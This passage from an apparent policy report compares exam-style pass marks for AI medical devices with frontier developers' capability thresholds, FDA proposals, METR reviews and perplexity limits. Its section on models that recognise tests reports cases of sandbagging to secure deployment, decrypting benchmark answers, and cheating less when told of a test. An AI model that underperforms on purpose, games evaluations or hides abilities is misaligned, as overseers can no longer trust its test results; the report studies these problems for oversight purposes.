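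| Area | Element | What testers might check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Whether it sends too few or too many people for urgent care |
| Safety | Staying within its role | Whether users can manipulate it, and whether it refuses too much |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines and drug interactions |
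| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions and premature conclusions |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy and coercive wording |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Repeated runs and reworded questions |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
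| Agents only | Acting safely | Noticing tool errors and asking a person before irreversible steps |

This list covers several abilities that multiple-choice questions barely test, including asking for missing information and recognising uncertainty. The consistency tests matter too, since even the best models in *Humanity's First Exam* did worse when they had to be right repeatedly.

The other part is clinical confirmation, for which the FDA lists five methods, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

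- running the device on past patients' data;
- "shadow deployment", in which it runs alongside real care but clinicians don't see its answers;
- conversations with actors trained to play patients;
- review of its work on real cases by clinicians;
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. The actors playing patients in the tests resemble those in the discontinued Step 2 Clinical Skills exam. The FDA also asks about using simulated patients. The Oxford study of medical chatbots is a reason for caution about them, because an AI playing the patient did much better with the chatbots than real people did.

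### Who writes and guards the exam

In the paper, the FDA warns that public benchmarks may be contaminated, saturated (most models score near the maximum) or unrepresentative of real patients. MedQA is saturated and has at least some risk of contamination. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FDA still defines benchmarking as the use of published, reusable tests, and would consider tests that companies write for their own devices. Neither kind is secret from the developer. The FDA asks whether qualified third parties could keep "sequestered" (held-out) datasets and run some of the assessment.

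It also suggests that the experts who judge answers should be independent of both the applicant and the model's developer. New York's experience with exams marked at pupils' own schools shows why independence matters. The FDA would hold an AI grader to the same standard. Innolitics favours AI grading because a few human experts could check a sample instead of marking everything, which would make long tests cheaper. But a company with access to the same grading model could practise against it and learn which kinds of answer score well.

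Grading errors also affect the pass mark. Suppose an AI grader misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. A device that answers 92% of questions correctly would score about 88% and fail a test with a pass mark of 90%. The regulator would therefore need to set the mark using the same grader or correct for its errors.

The licensing proposals are less specific on these points. Bergman wants specialists from medical education, hospital accreditation and the specialty boards to help set the benchmarks, while Bressman and colleagues would ideally have a federal board run the whole system. Penn LDI's accounts of the two proposals don't explain how anyone would keep the test questions secret.

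Exam questions would also be harder to keep secret than they are for the USMLE. A student leaves the test centre with only what they can remember, but a company that runs its model on its own servers receives the full text of every question. The examiner would have to run the model on computers that the company can't access, or treat the questions as public after one use. Bergman's plan, which relies on real USMLE exams, could therefore expose questions that the NBME still needs for students.

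### What the pass mark is compared with

Bergman would compare models with the median test-taker, a much more demanding standard than the minimum competence the USMLE requires. The median Step 2 CK score among recent first-time candidates from US and Canadian schools was about 250, 32 points above the pass mark, so half of those candidates would fail Bergman's proposed test for AI. One argument for the higher standard is that a model's blind spot affects patients wherever the model is used, not just one doctor's patients.

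But the median depends on how hard students study. Many now seem to study less for Step 1 because they need only a pass, so the median there may have fallen. That would make the standard easier for AI to meet for a reason unrelated to patient safety. The NBME would also have to calculate the Step 1 median from scores that candidates never see. And the standard might do little to distinguish between leading models, since they already score well above 90% on USMLE-style questions. Most unsuitable models would then be found only during the supervised period.

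The FDA leaves open whom a device should be compared with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two of its options, a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". Suppose a device gives the panel's agreed answer in 85% of cases and a median clinician does so in 80%. The device would pass if it had to do at least as well as the clinician, but fail if it had to match the panel in 90% of cases.

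Small studies can't reliably distinguish such results. If the device's errors and the clinician's are independent, the difference of five percentage points has a standard error of about 2.4 points with 500 cases and 5.4 points with 100. A device might also beat the median clinician on overall accuracy by doing very well on colds and rashes while missing more heart attacks, so emergencies would need their own pass mark.

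Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) adds that the FDA asks whether to compare devices with generalists or specialists. For devices that assist clinicians, the agency might measure how well clinician and device perform together. It also asks whether to sometimes compare a device with the care a patient would otherwise get, which could mean a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. That comparison might justify using a mediocre system at Bergman's rural health centre but not at a city hospital, which would make a single national pass mark hard to defend.

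Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA doesn't discuss how companies should determine the requirements on which they would base their pass marks. Lenz thinks the FDA should arguably have settled this before addressing risk and assessment methods.

### Attempts and published scores

Penn LDI mentions no limit on attempts in its accounts of the licensing proposals, and neither do Innolitics and Wilson Sonsini in their detailed accounts of the FDA paper. The FDA does suggest that applicants set their methods and pass marks in advance. This would stop a company from choosing an easier mark after seeing its results, but the company could still test many versions privately and submit the best.

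If a good device had a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, one for each element, it would pass all ten only about 60% of the time. A regulator would have to use longer tests, allow some retakes or accept failing many good devices.

State licensing could also give companies more attempts. If ten states each wrote their own exam, a company with a borderline system could apply to all of them and advertise whichever licence it received. The Cicero bill defines "reciprocity" states as those with similar provisional schemes, so a pass in one might help a company elsewhere. The USMLE avoids this problem because its limit on attempts applies across the country. Bergman advises states to let a federal body certify clinical competence and to concentrate on rules on matters such as supervision and insurance coverage.

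It is also unclear whether the public would see scores. The database that Bressman and colleagues propose would cover disciplined models and their corrective plans. The public reporting that the FDA describes could mean test scores, patient outcomes or only disciplinary action. Innolitics hopes for a common exam that would let FDA reviewers compare scores between applications. If the FDA published those scores, companies could compete for rank, as they did on MedQA.

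If a licensing body published only passes, hospitals would know too little to choose between devices. To address this, Bergman proposes that hospitals test each system on their own patients. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection, as evidence that a vendor's good results may not hold up elsewhere. Local tests are also harder to game than a national exam, because a company can't easily prepare for every hospital's records. But small clinics of the kind Bergman describes could rarely afford them.

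### When the model changes

Unlike a doctor, an AI product that passed an exam can be running a different model the next day. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol led Vals AI's MedQA results in October 2026, and by December Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 Sol. Under the annual retests that Bressman and colleagues propose, patients could use several versions that hadn't taken the exam.

The proposals also differ on what they would license. In Dattani's account, Bressman and colleagues would license the base model. The FDA would assess the finished product as patients or clinicians use it, including its instructions, safety filters and links to medical records. Testing the finished product would prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode, in which the version that people rated was not the one Meta released. However, even a change to the product's instructions could then require a new test.

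The FDA suggests retesting devices against preset thresholds, both on a schedule and after events such as a change of model. Retesting would also catch many devices that had passed by luck, because they would probably fail the next test. Frequent retests would sometimes fail good systems. A system with a 5% chance of failing each test would have about a 46% chance of failing at least once in 12 monthly tests. Allowing one immediate retake each month would cut that chance to about 3%.

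Each retest would need new questions, because results on old ones might not show whether an update had made a device worse.

Many medical products run on another company's model, which may change without the manufacturer's knowledge. Innolitics suggests rerunning a test every night to detect such changes. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering rules under which a manufacturer would only have to record some changes in its own files but would need permission before making others. The manufacturer could also get advance approval for a plan that describes expected changes and how it would test them.

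The FDA also proposes a voluntary confidential file in which the developer of a general-purpose model would describe its training data, known failures and plans for announcing updates. Manufacturers could refer to the file in their applications. The file might help reviewers check for contamination, but the FDA notes that developers have little incentive to disclose so much.

### Testing less before release and more afterwards

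The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells the services that such monitoring would require, supports this because a study before release covers one version of the device and one group of patients, and can cost more than a young company can afford. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

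Monitoring can miss rare errors unless it is extensive. Suppose a chatbot holds 100,000 conversations a month and makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000. If clinicians review 500 random conversations a month, they have about a 39% chance of seeing at least one of that month's 100 mistakes. Reviewers could improve their odds by focusing on conversations about serious symptoms, but patients would still be at risk during the review. Relying on monitoring therefore makes more sense for devices whose mistakes are easy to reverse.

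### Responses and doubts

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the autumn, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and commenters disagreed widely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to general "competency" because the term suggests that a system has humanlike ability. The Chamber would test the specific tasks a device performs, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. Both examples are among the FDA's ten elements, and the FDA would choose elements to fit each device, so their positions are closer than the objection implies.

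The Chamber's warning about sharp lines between risk categories is more serious. If a small difference in how a company describes a device leads to much heavier regulation, companies will design products to fall just inside the lighter category. This is also gaming around a threshold, but it happens before any testing. The Chamber, whose members include companies that make these devices, wants clear criteria, worked examples and requirements that rise gradually with risk. Gradual requirements would help in setting how much evidence each device needs, but the FDA would still have to decide whether to allow the device.

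Liability is also disputed. Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and hospital responsible when AI performs high-risk tasks, and the developer when it performs lower-risk tasks more independently. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups of healthcare providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, since developers are best placed to evaluate their own products.

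A pass/fail licence gives a company no reason to improve a product that is already well above the pass mark, but the risk of being sued does. Putting more liability on developers would therefore offset this weakness. The Cicero bill would instead reduce liability for companies with provisional licences by limiting the damages that patients could receive for harms such as pain and suffering.

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal "a clever thought experiment" in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published with the article by Bressman and colleagues. They like its flexibility and the prospect of continuous evaluation. But they expect a central regulator will still have to check each model for possible harms before use, and they doubt medical boards could develop enough expertise in AI. Bressman and colleagues suggest letting the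 FDA keep its role before release, which would address the first concern. The second would remain, because state boards would still have to investigate complaints about software.

The AMA has called for oversight proportionate to risk. An AMA resolution also calls for the association to study how licensing AI for clinical work would affect doctors and patients. The AMA represents the profession whose work such systems might take over, so it has an interest in strict limits as well as a concern for patients. The Cicero Institute's supporters would say that clinicians on a licensing board have the same motives.

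Nobody has settled which authority could issue such a licence. States license people to practise medicine, while the FDA regulates devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts among legal experts about the FDA's power over devices that can do a doctor's job. Lenz thinks that the proposed tests before release fit the FDA's existing processes, but that the proposed monitoring afterwards may need new powers. The Cicero bill treats clinical AI as a professional service rather than a federally regulated device. A state can't decide that alone, because federal law defines "medical device", so a company with a state licence might still need the FDA's permission.

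Formal rules may be a long way off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued important guidance only years later. In the meantime, the FDA made policy through decisions on individual products, and as early as 2020 it began approving plans for future changes to devices, before Congress had explicitly authorised such plans. The first standards for generative AI in medicine may emerge the same way, through agreements between the FDA and individual companies on what each device has to pass.

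## Pass/fail thresholds in decisions to release frontier AI

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, still make most release decisions themselves, whereas the FDA can keep a medical device off the market. They test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and turn the results into a yes-or-no decision.

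### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards or blocks release. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines both. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

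A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold. Anthropic treats its recent models as having CB-1 abilities and releases them with protections, including software that screens conversations as they happen and security against theft of the model. It also sells the same model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

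The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two levels. A model that reaches "High" in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes newer rules that require staff to write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the model is safe. A model must also go through a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

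Some of Anthropic's tests for CB-1 have numerical thresholds. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, where experts average 0.22. But on another test it fell far short of even the "low concern" level. Anthropic concluded that the model might have crossed CB-1 and chose to treat it as if it had.

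Anthropic decides whether a model meets the CB-2 threshold by weighing automated tests, trials with scientists and the opinions of experts who try to plan an attack with the model's help, rather than by using a single score. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, the version of the policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes/no thresholds and more on overall risk. The standard can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. The USMLE's standard changes too, but a committee that includes no candidates sets it, whereas Anthropic sets the threshold for its own models.

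### The biology verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the evidence. In one exercise, teams spent 16 hours using the model to write research plans. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the previous model, Claude Opus 5.5. If both exercises lasted 16 hours, or two working days, Mythos 5.2 made the work about seven and a half times faster, compared with about four times for Opus 5.5.

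On the other side, no plan in any of these exercises had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited only loosely relevant papers and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which technical details mattered.

Anthropic had reached the same verdict on its three previous leading models. Anthropic (2026) said the judgment was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 found that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

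| Model | Crossed CB-2? | Evidence published with the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | No | A much less clear judgment than before |
| Mythos 5.1 | No | Modest gains; no expert rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist |
| Opus 5.5 | No | Work worth 8.4 working days without the model |
| Mythos 5.2 | No | Work worth 15 working days; no plan above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |

Someone who saw only the middle column would think nothing had changed.

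Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees with the verdict on Mythos 5.2, but he wants Anthropic to explain what higher number would have crossed the threshold. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses and suddenly make them much more capable in people's hands. He is not convinced that these tests would detect that change in advance.

A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose a project has five stages and fails if any one of them fails. If a team using the model has a 90% chance of success at each of four stages and a 10% chance at the fifth, it completes the project about 7% of the time. Raising its chance at the fifth stage to 90% increases the completion rate to about 59%. An examiner who tracked only the completion rate would see a low number until shortly before it jumped. Scoring each stage separately would show that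 a single weakness was keeping the rate low.

The expert ratings are also less precise than a verdict suggests. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to rate how much the model helped from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning the insight of a world-leading specialist. Biology experts gave a median of 2. Of the three chemistry experts, two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist (a 3) and the third gave it a 0. Their average is 2, with a standard error of about 1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* accepts Anthropic's conclusion about the model but criticises Anthropic for relying on what may have been fewer than ten experts and for publishing no outside assessment of the biology evidence.

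### When a lower score is the better result

A developer that wants to release a model with fewer restrictions needs the model's dangerous abilities to stay below a maximum, whereas a doctor gets a licence by scoring above a minimum. As with any pass mark, the incentive to influence the score is strongest near the threshold, but here the developer benefits from a lower score.

The easiest way to get a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is to put little effort into elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance. Elicitation can involve better instructions, extra tools, more computing time or more attempts. If a model completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, the score will be 10% on a test that allows one attempt, but someone who can make 20 independent attempts and recognise a success has about an 88% chance of at least one. Too few attempts therefore make a capable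 model look safe, whereas the problem on a licensing exam is that unlimited retakes make a weak candidate look competent.

Weak testing can happen without any intent to deceive. One of Anthropic's tests for CB-2 was a task in modelling and designing RNA sequences. People could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use, a specialised processor and about a million tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources and asks Anthropic to show how the score changes when the model has more.

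Safety training can also lower a score, because a model may refuse to answer a question about viruses even when it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore ran some of its biology tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 with its refusal training removed. Even that version refused or did worse than it could on a small share of the tasks.

A developer can also discount a result after seeing it. Mythos 5.1, again without its safeguards, scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, and the Oxford study of medical chatbots also found simulated people a poor substitute for real ones. But a medical student can't have a failed exam declared inconclusive because the questions were unrealistic. A developer's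 objections to a test would be easier to believe if it stated them before running the test.

Commercial incentives sometimes favor high scores instead. Customers want a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its strongest model yet for cybersecurity. A developer with such customers has a reason to publish high scores on public cybersecurity benchmarks while arguing that the model stays below the danger threshold. Outsiders can compare the two claims only if they can see the scores behind both.

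### Models that recognise tests

The model can also distort the result if it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, or deliberately underperforms, which they call sandbagging. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a case from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo and METR, another testing organisation, in its written reasoning and identified scenarios as tests of its alignment. It also underperformed on purpose so that its developer would still deploy it.

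A model that recognises a test can also use that knowledge to raise its score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, and decrypted the answers. Doing this on a licensing exam could turn a fail into a pass, whereas the worry with a test for dangerous capabilities is that the model will recognise it and hide what it can do.

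Models seem to be recognising tests more often. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test shaped the model's choices. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), this happened in 43% of the behavioural audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. If it made the model more careful, the audit results look too good, and a reader can't tell by how much.

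In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who posts as peralice put models in a situation designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one sentence that told the model it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. If a regulator set the limit at 10%, Fable 5.2 would pass with the sentence and fail without it. The experiment covered a single situation and took only a few days, and peralice calls the findings tentative. Most real tests also don't tell the model that it is being tested.

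Developers can't easily remove a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, describes a small training run meant to make a model less deceptive. The researchers had filtered out the examples in which the model mentioned being tested, but its awareness of tests still rose during training.

A series of scores gives outsiders some chance of noticing that a model is deliberately underperforming. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training and looks at the trend. A version that suddenly does worse on virology while improving at the rest of biology would deserve a closer look. A series of "not crossed" verdicts could not reveal that drop, because a model that underperforms on purpose gets the same verdict as one that lacks the ability.

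### What METR's reviews add

METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed two judgments in Anthropic's August Risk Report. One was that, as of 15 July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that this was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

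Outsiders can better judge how long a verdict is likely to last if they know the reason for it. Good safeguards that keep the risk low may also work on the next model, but a verdict that rests on a model's limited ability becomes less reliable with every improvement. Anthropic released major models on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November, so a thin margin could disappear within weeks.

Outsiders also need to know whether the tests would have given a different result if the risk had been higher. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that they would, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Suppose someone thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the model then passes a test that never flags safe models. If the test flags 90% of dangerous models, they should lower their estimate to about 2%. If it flags only 30%, they should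 lower it only to about 15%, even though the published verdict is the same.

The public report also left out examples that Jurkovic and colleagues saw in Anthropic's internal version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they worked only from the internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

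METR had much more access when it reviewed the other judgment, about AI that speeds up research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 was still below this threshold. In September, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it, partly because the company had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in its pace of AI progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three times. The estimate came later than the September verdict and may not measure quite the same thing.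 But if the best estimate is 1.9 and the limit is 2, a small change in method could reverse the result.

METR (2026) also tested Mythos 5.2 itself before release. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text. Readers who know this can give the conclusion somewhat less weight. They can't make that adjustment if a company reports only that outside testing supported its verdict.

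### Government approval

The US government has begun to influence these decisions. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the law and national security publication Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

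Unlike with a medical licence, applicants and the public have little way of knowing the standard used in the Trump administration's AI testing framework. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose how the framework worked. Outsiders can see whether a model is on sale, but not which tests the government ran or how close the model came to failing.

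Secrecy of this kind makes the tests harder to game, because a developer can't train a model to stay just below a limit it doesn't know. But the developer can still try to influence the officials who decide, and the public can't check their decisions against a published standard. A developer that wants to comply also can't tell which safeguards would be enough.

Thirty days is little time to test a model thoroughly. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, 47 days before its release. A government team that started 30 days before release would have to use tests it had already prepared or rely on the developer's results.

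The MONITOR Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as one of three major proposals in Congress, none of which was law in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

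If a regulator approved a model, the public would learn only that it had met the standard, unless the regulator also had to publish its reasons or results. Announcing a refusal would alert criminals and foreign governments that a company held a model with dangerous abilities, which would make the model a more attractive target for theft. The regulator might therefore have to keep some refusals confidential for a while, and outsiders would then not know how many models had failed.

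A compulsory scheme would have one clear advantage over the companies' own thresholds, since the regulator could write the tests and keep them from the developer. But a developer whose model was refused could lower the model's score either by removing the dangerous ability or by training the model to hide it. A regulator that looked only at the new score might not be able to tell which the developer had done.

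### The case for secrecy and the case for scores

Security is a good reason to withhold some results. A detailed report on a biology test could show an attacker which steps a model handles well and where its advice needs checking. Publishing the questions would also let developers train on them and make later models more likely to recognise the test.

Neither reason justifies withholding every number. Anthropic published its expert ratings and the scale behind them without explaining how to make a weapon. A feasibility rating of 3 out of 10 helps an outsider judge the margin but gives an attacker almost no practical help.

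Secrecy also reduces gaming only if it keeps information from the people who could game the test. A developer that writes and runs its own test already knows the questions, the score and the limit. Hiding the score from everyone else removes a check on the developer without changing its incentives near the limit.

Publishing scores could encourage companies to compete on dangerous abilities, especially in cybersecurity, where a high score attracts customers. This is less of a concern in biology, because few companies would want to advertise that their model was the best at planning a biological attack.

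The main drawback of hiding the margin is that people lose advance warning. Suppose four successive models score 20, 30, 40 and 48 against a limit of 50. People who can see the scores know after the third model that the limit is close, and they can prepare safeguards, laws or vaccines. Those who are told only whether each model passed see four passes and then a sudden fail. They also can't tell that measurement error could easily have put the fourth model over the limit.

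Independent reviewers could see full results under confidentiality rules and publish the size of the margin with a range of uncertainty. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends a similar arrangement, in which an outside assessor sees all the non-public data and publishes conclusions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has already assessed one of Anthropic's risk reports. The developer would have to give up its right to edit or veto the findings, except to remove dangerous details.

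### Limiting capability by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on general capability instead of on particular dangers. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to raise that limit over time. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity.

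Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N words that actually come next in a passage, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better prediction means lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum allowed perplexity.

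The measure has some advantages for this purpose. It takes little computation, requires no panel of experts and gives a continuous number, so everyone could see how close each developer was to the limit. Publishing it would give an attacker no information about weapons.

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.

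A developer could raise a model's perplexity without making the model less capable. If the model gives each correct word a probability of 50%, its perplexity is 2. The developer could flatten the probabilities so that each correct word gets 25% but still ranks first. Perplexity would double to 4, but the model would produce the same text if it always wrote its top-ranked word.

Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/8, its perplexity on that word is 8. If another splits the word into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, even though both models gave the whole word the same probability. A rule would have to measure prediction per character or per byte to make the models comparable.

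Contamination would work against the developer, because a model that had memorised leaked test passages would predict them easily, look more capable and score closer to the limit. The developer would have a reason to keep those passages out of the training data, or even to train the model to predict them badly. An examiner could respond by using fresh text and by rescaling flattened probabilities to recover the model's best predictions.

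Those precautions would not address Kaplan's other objection, that the limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at writing software or doing research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its model's dangerous abilities kept growing.
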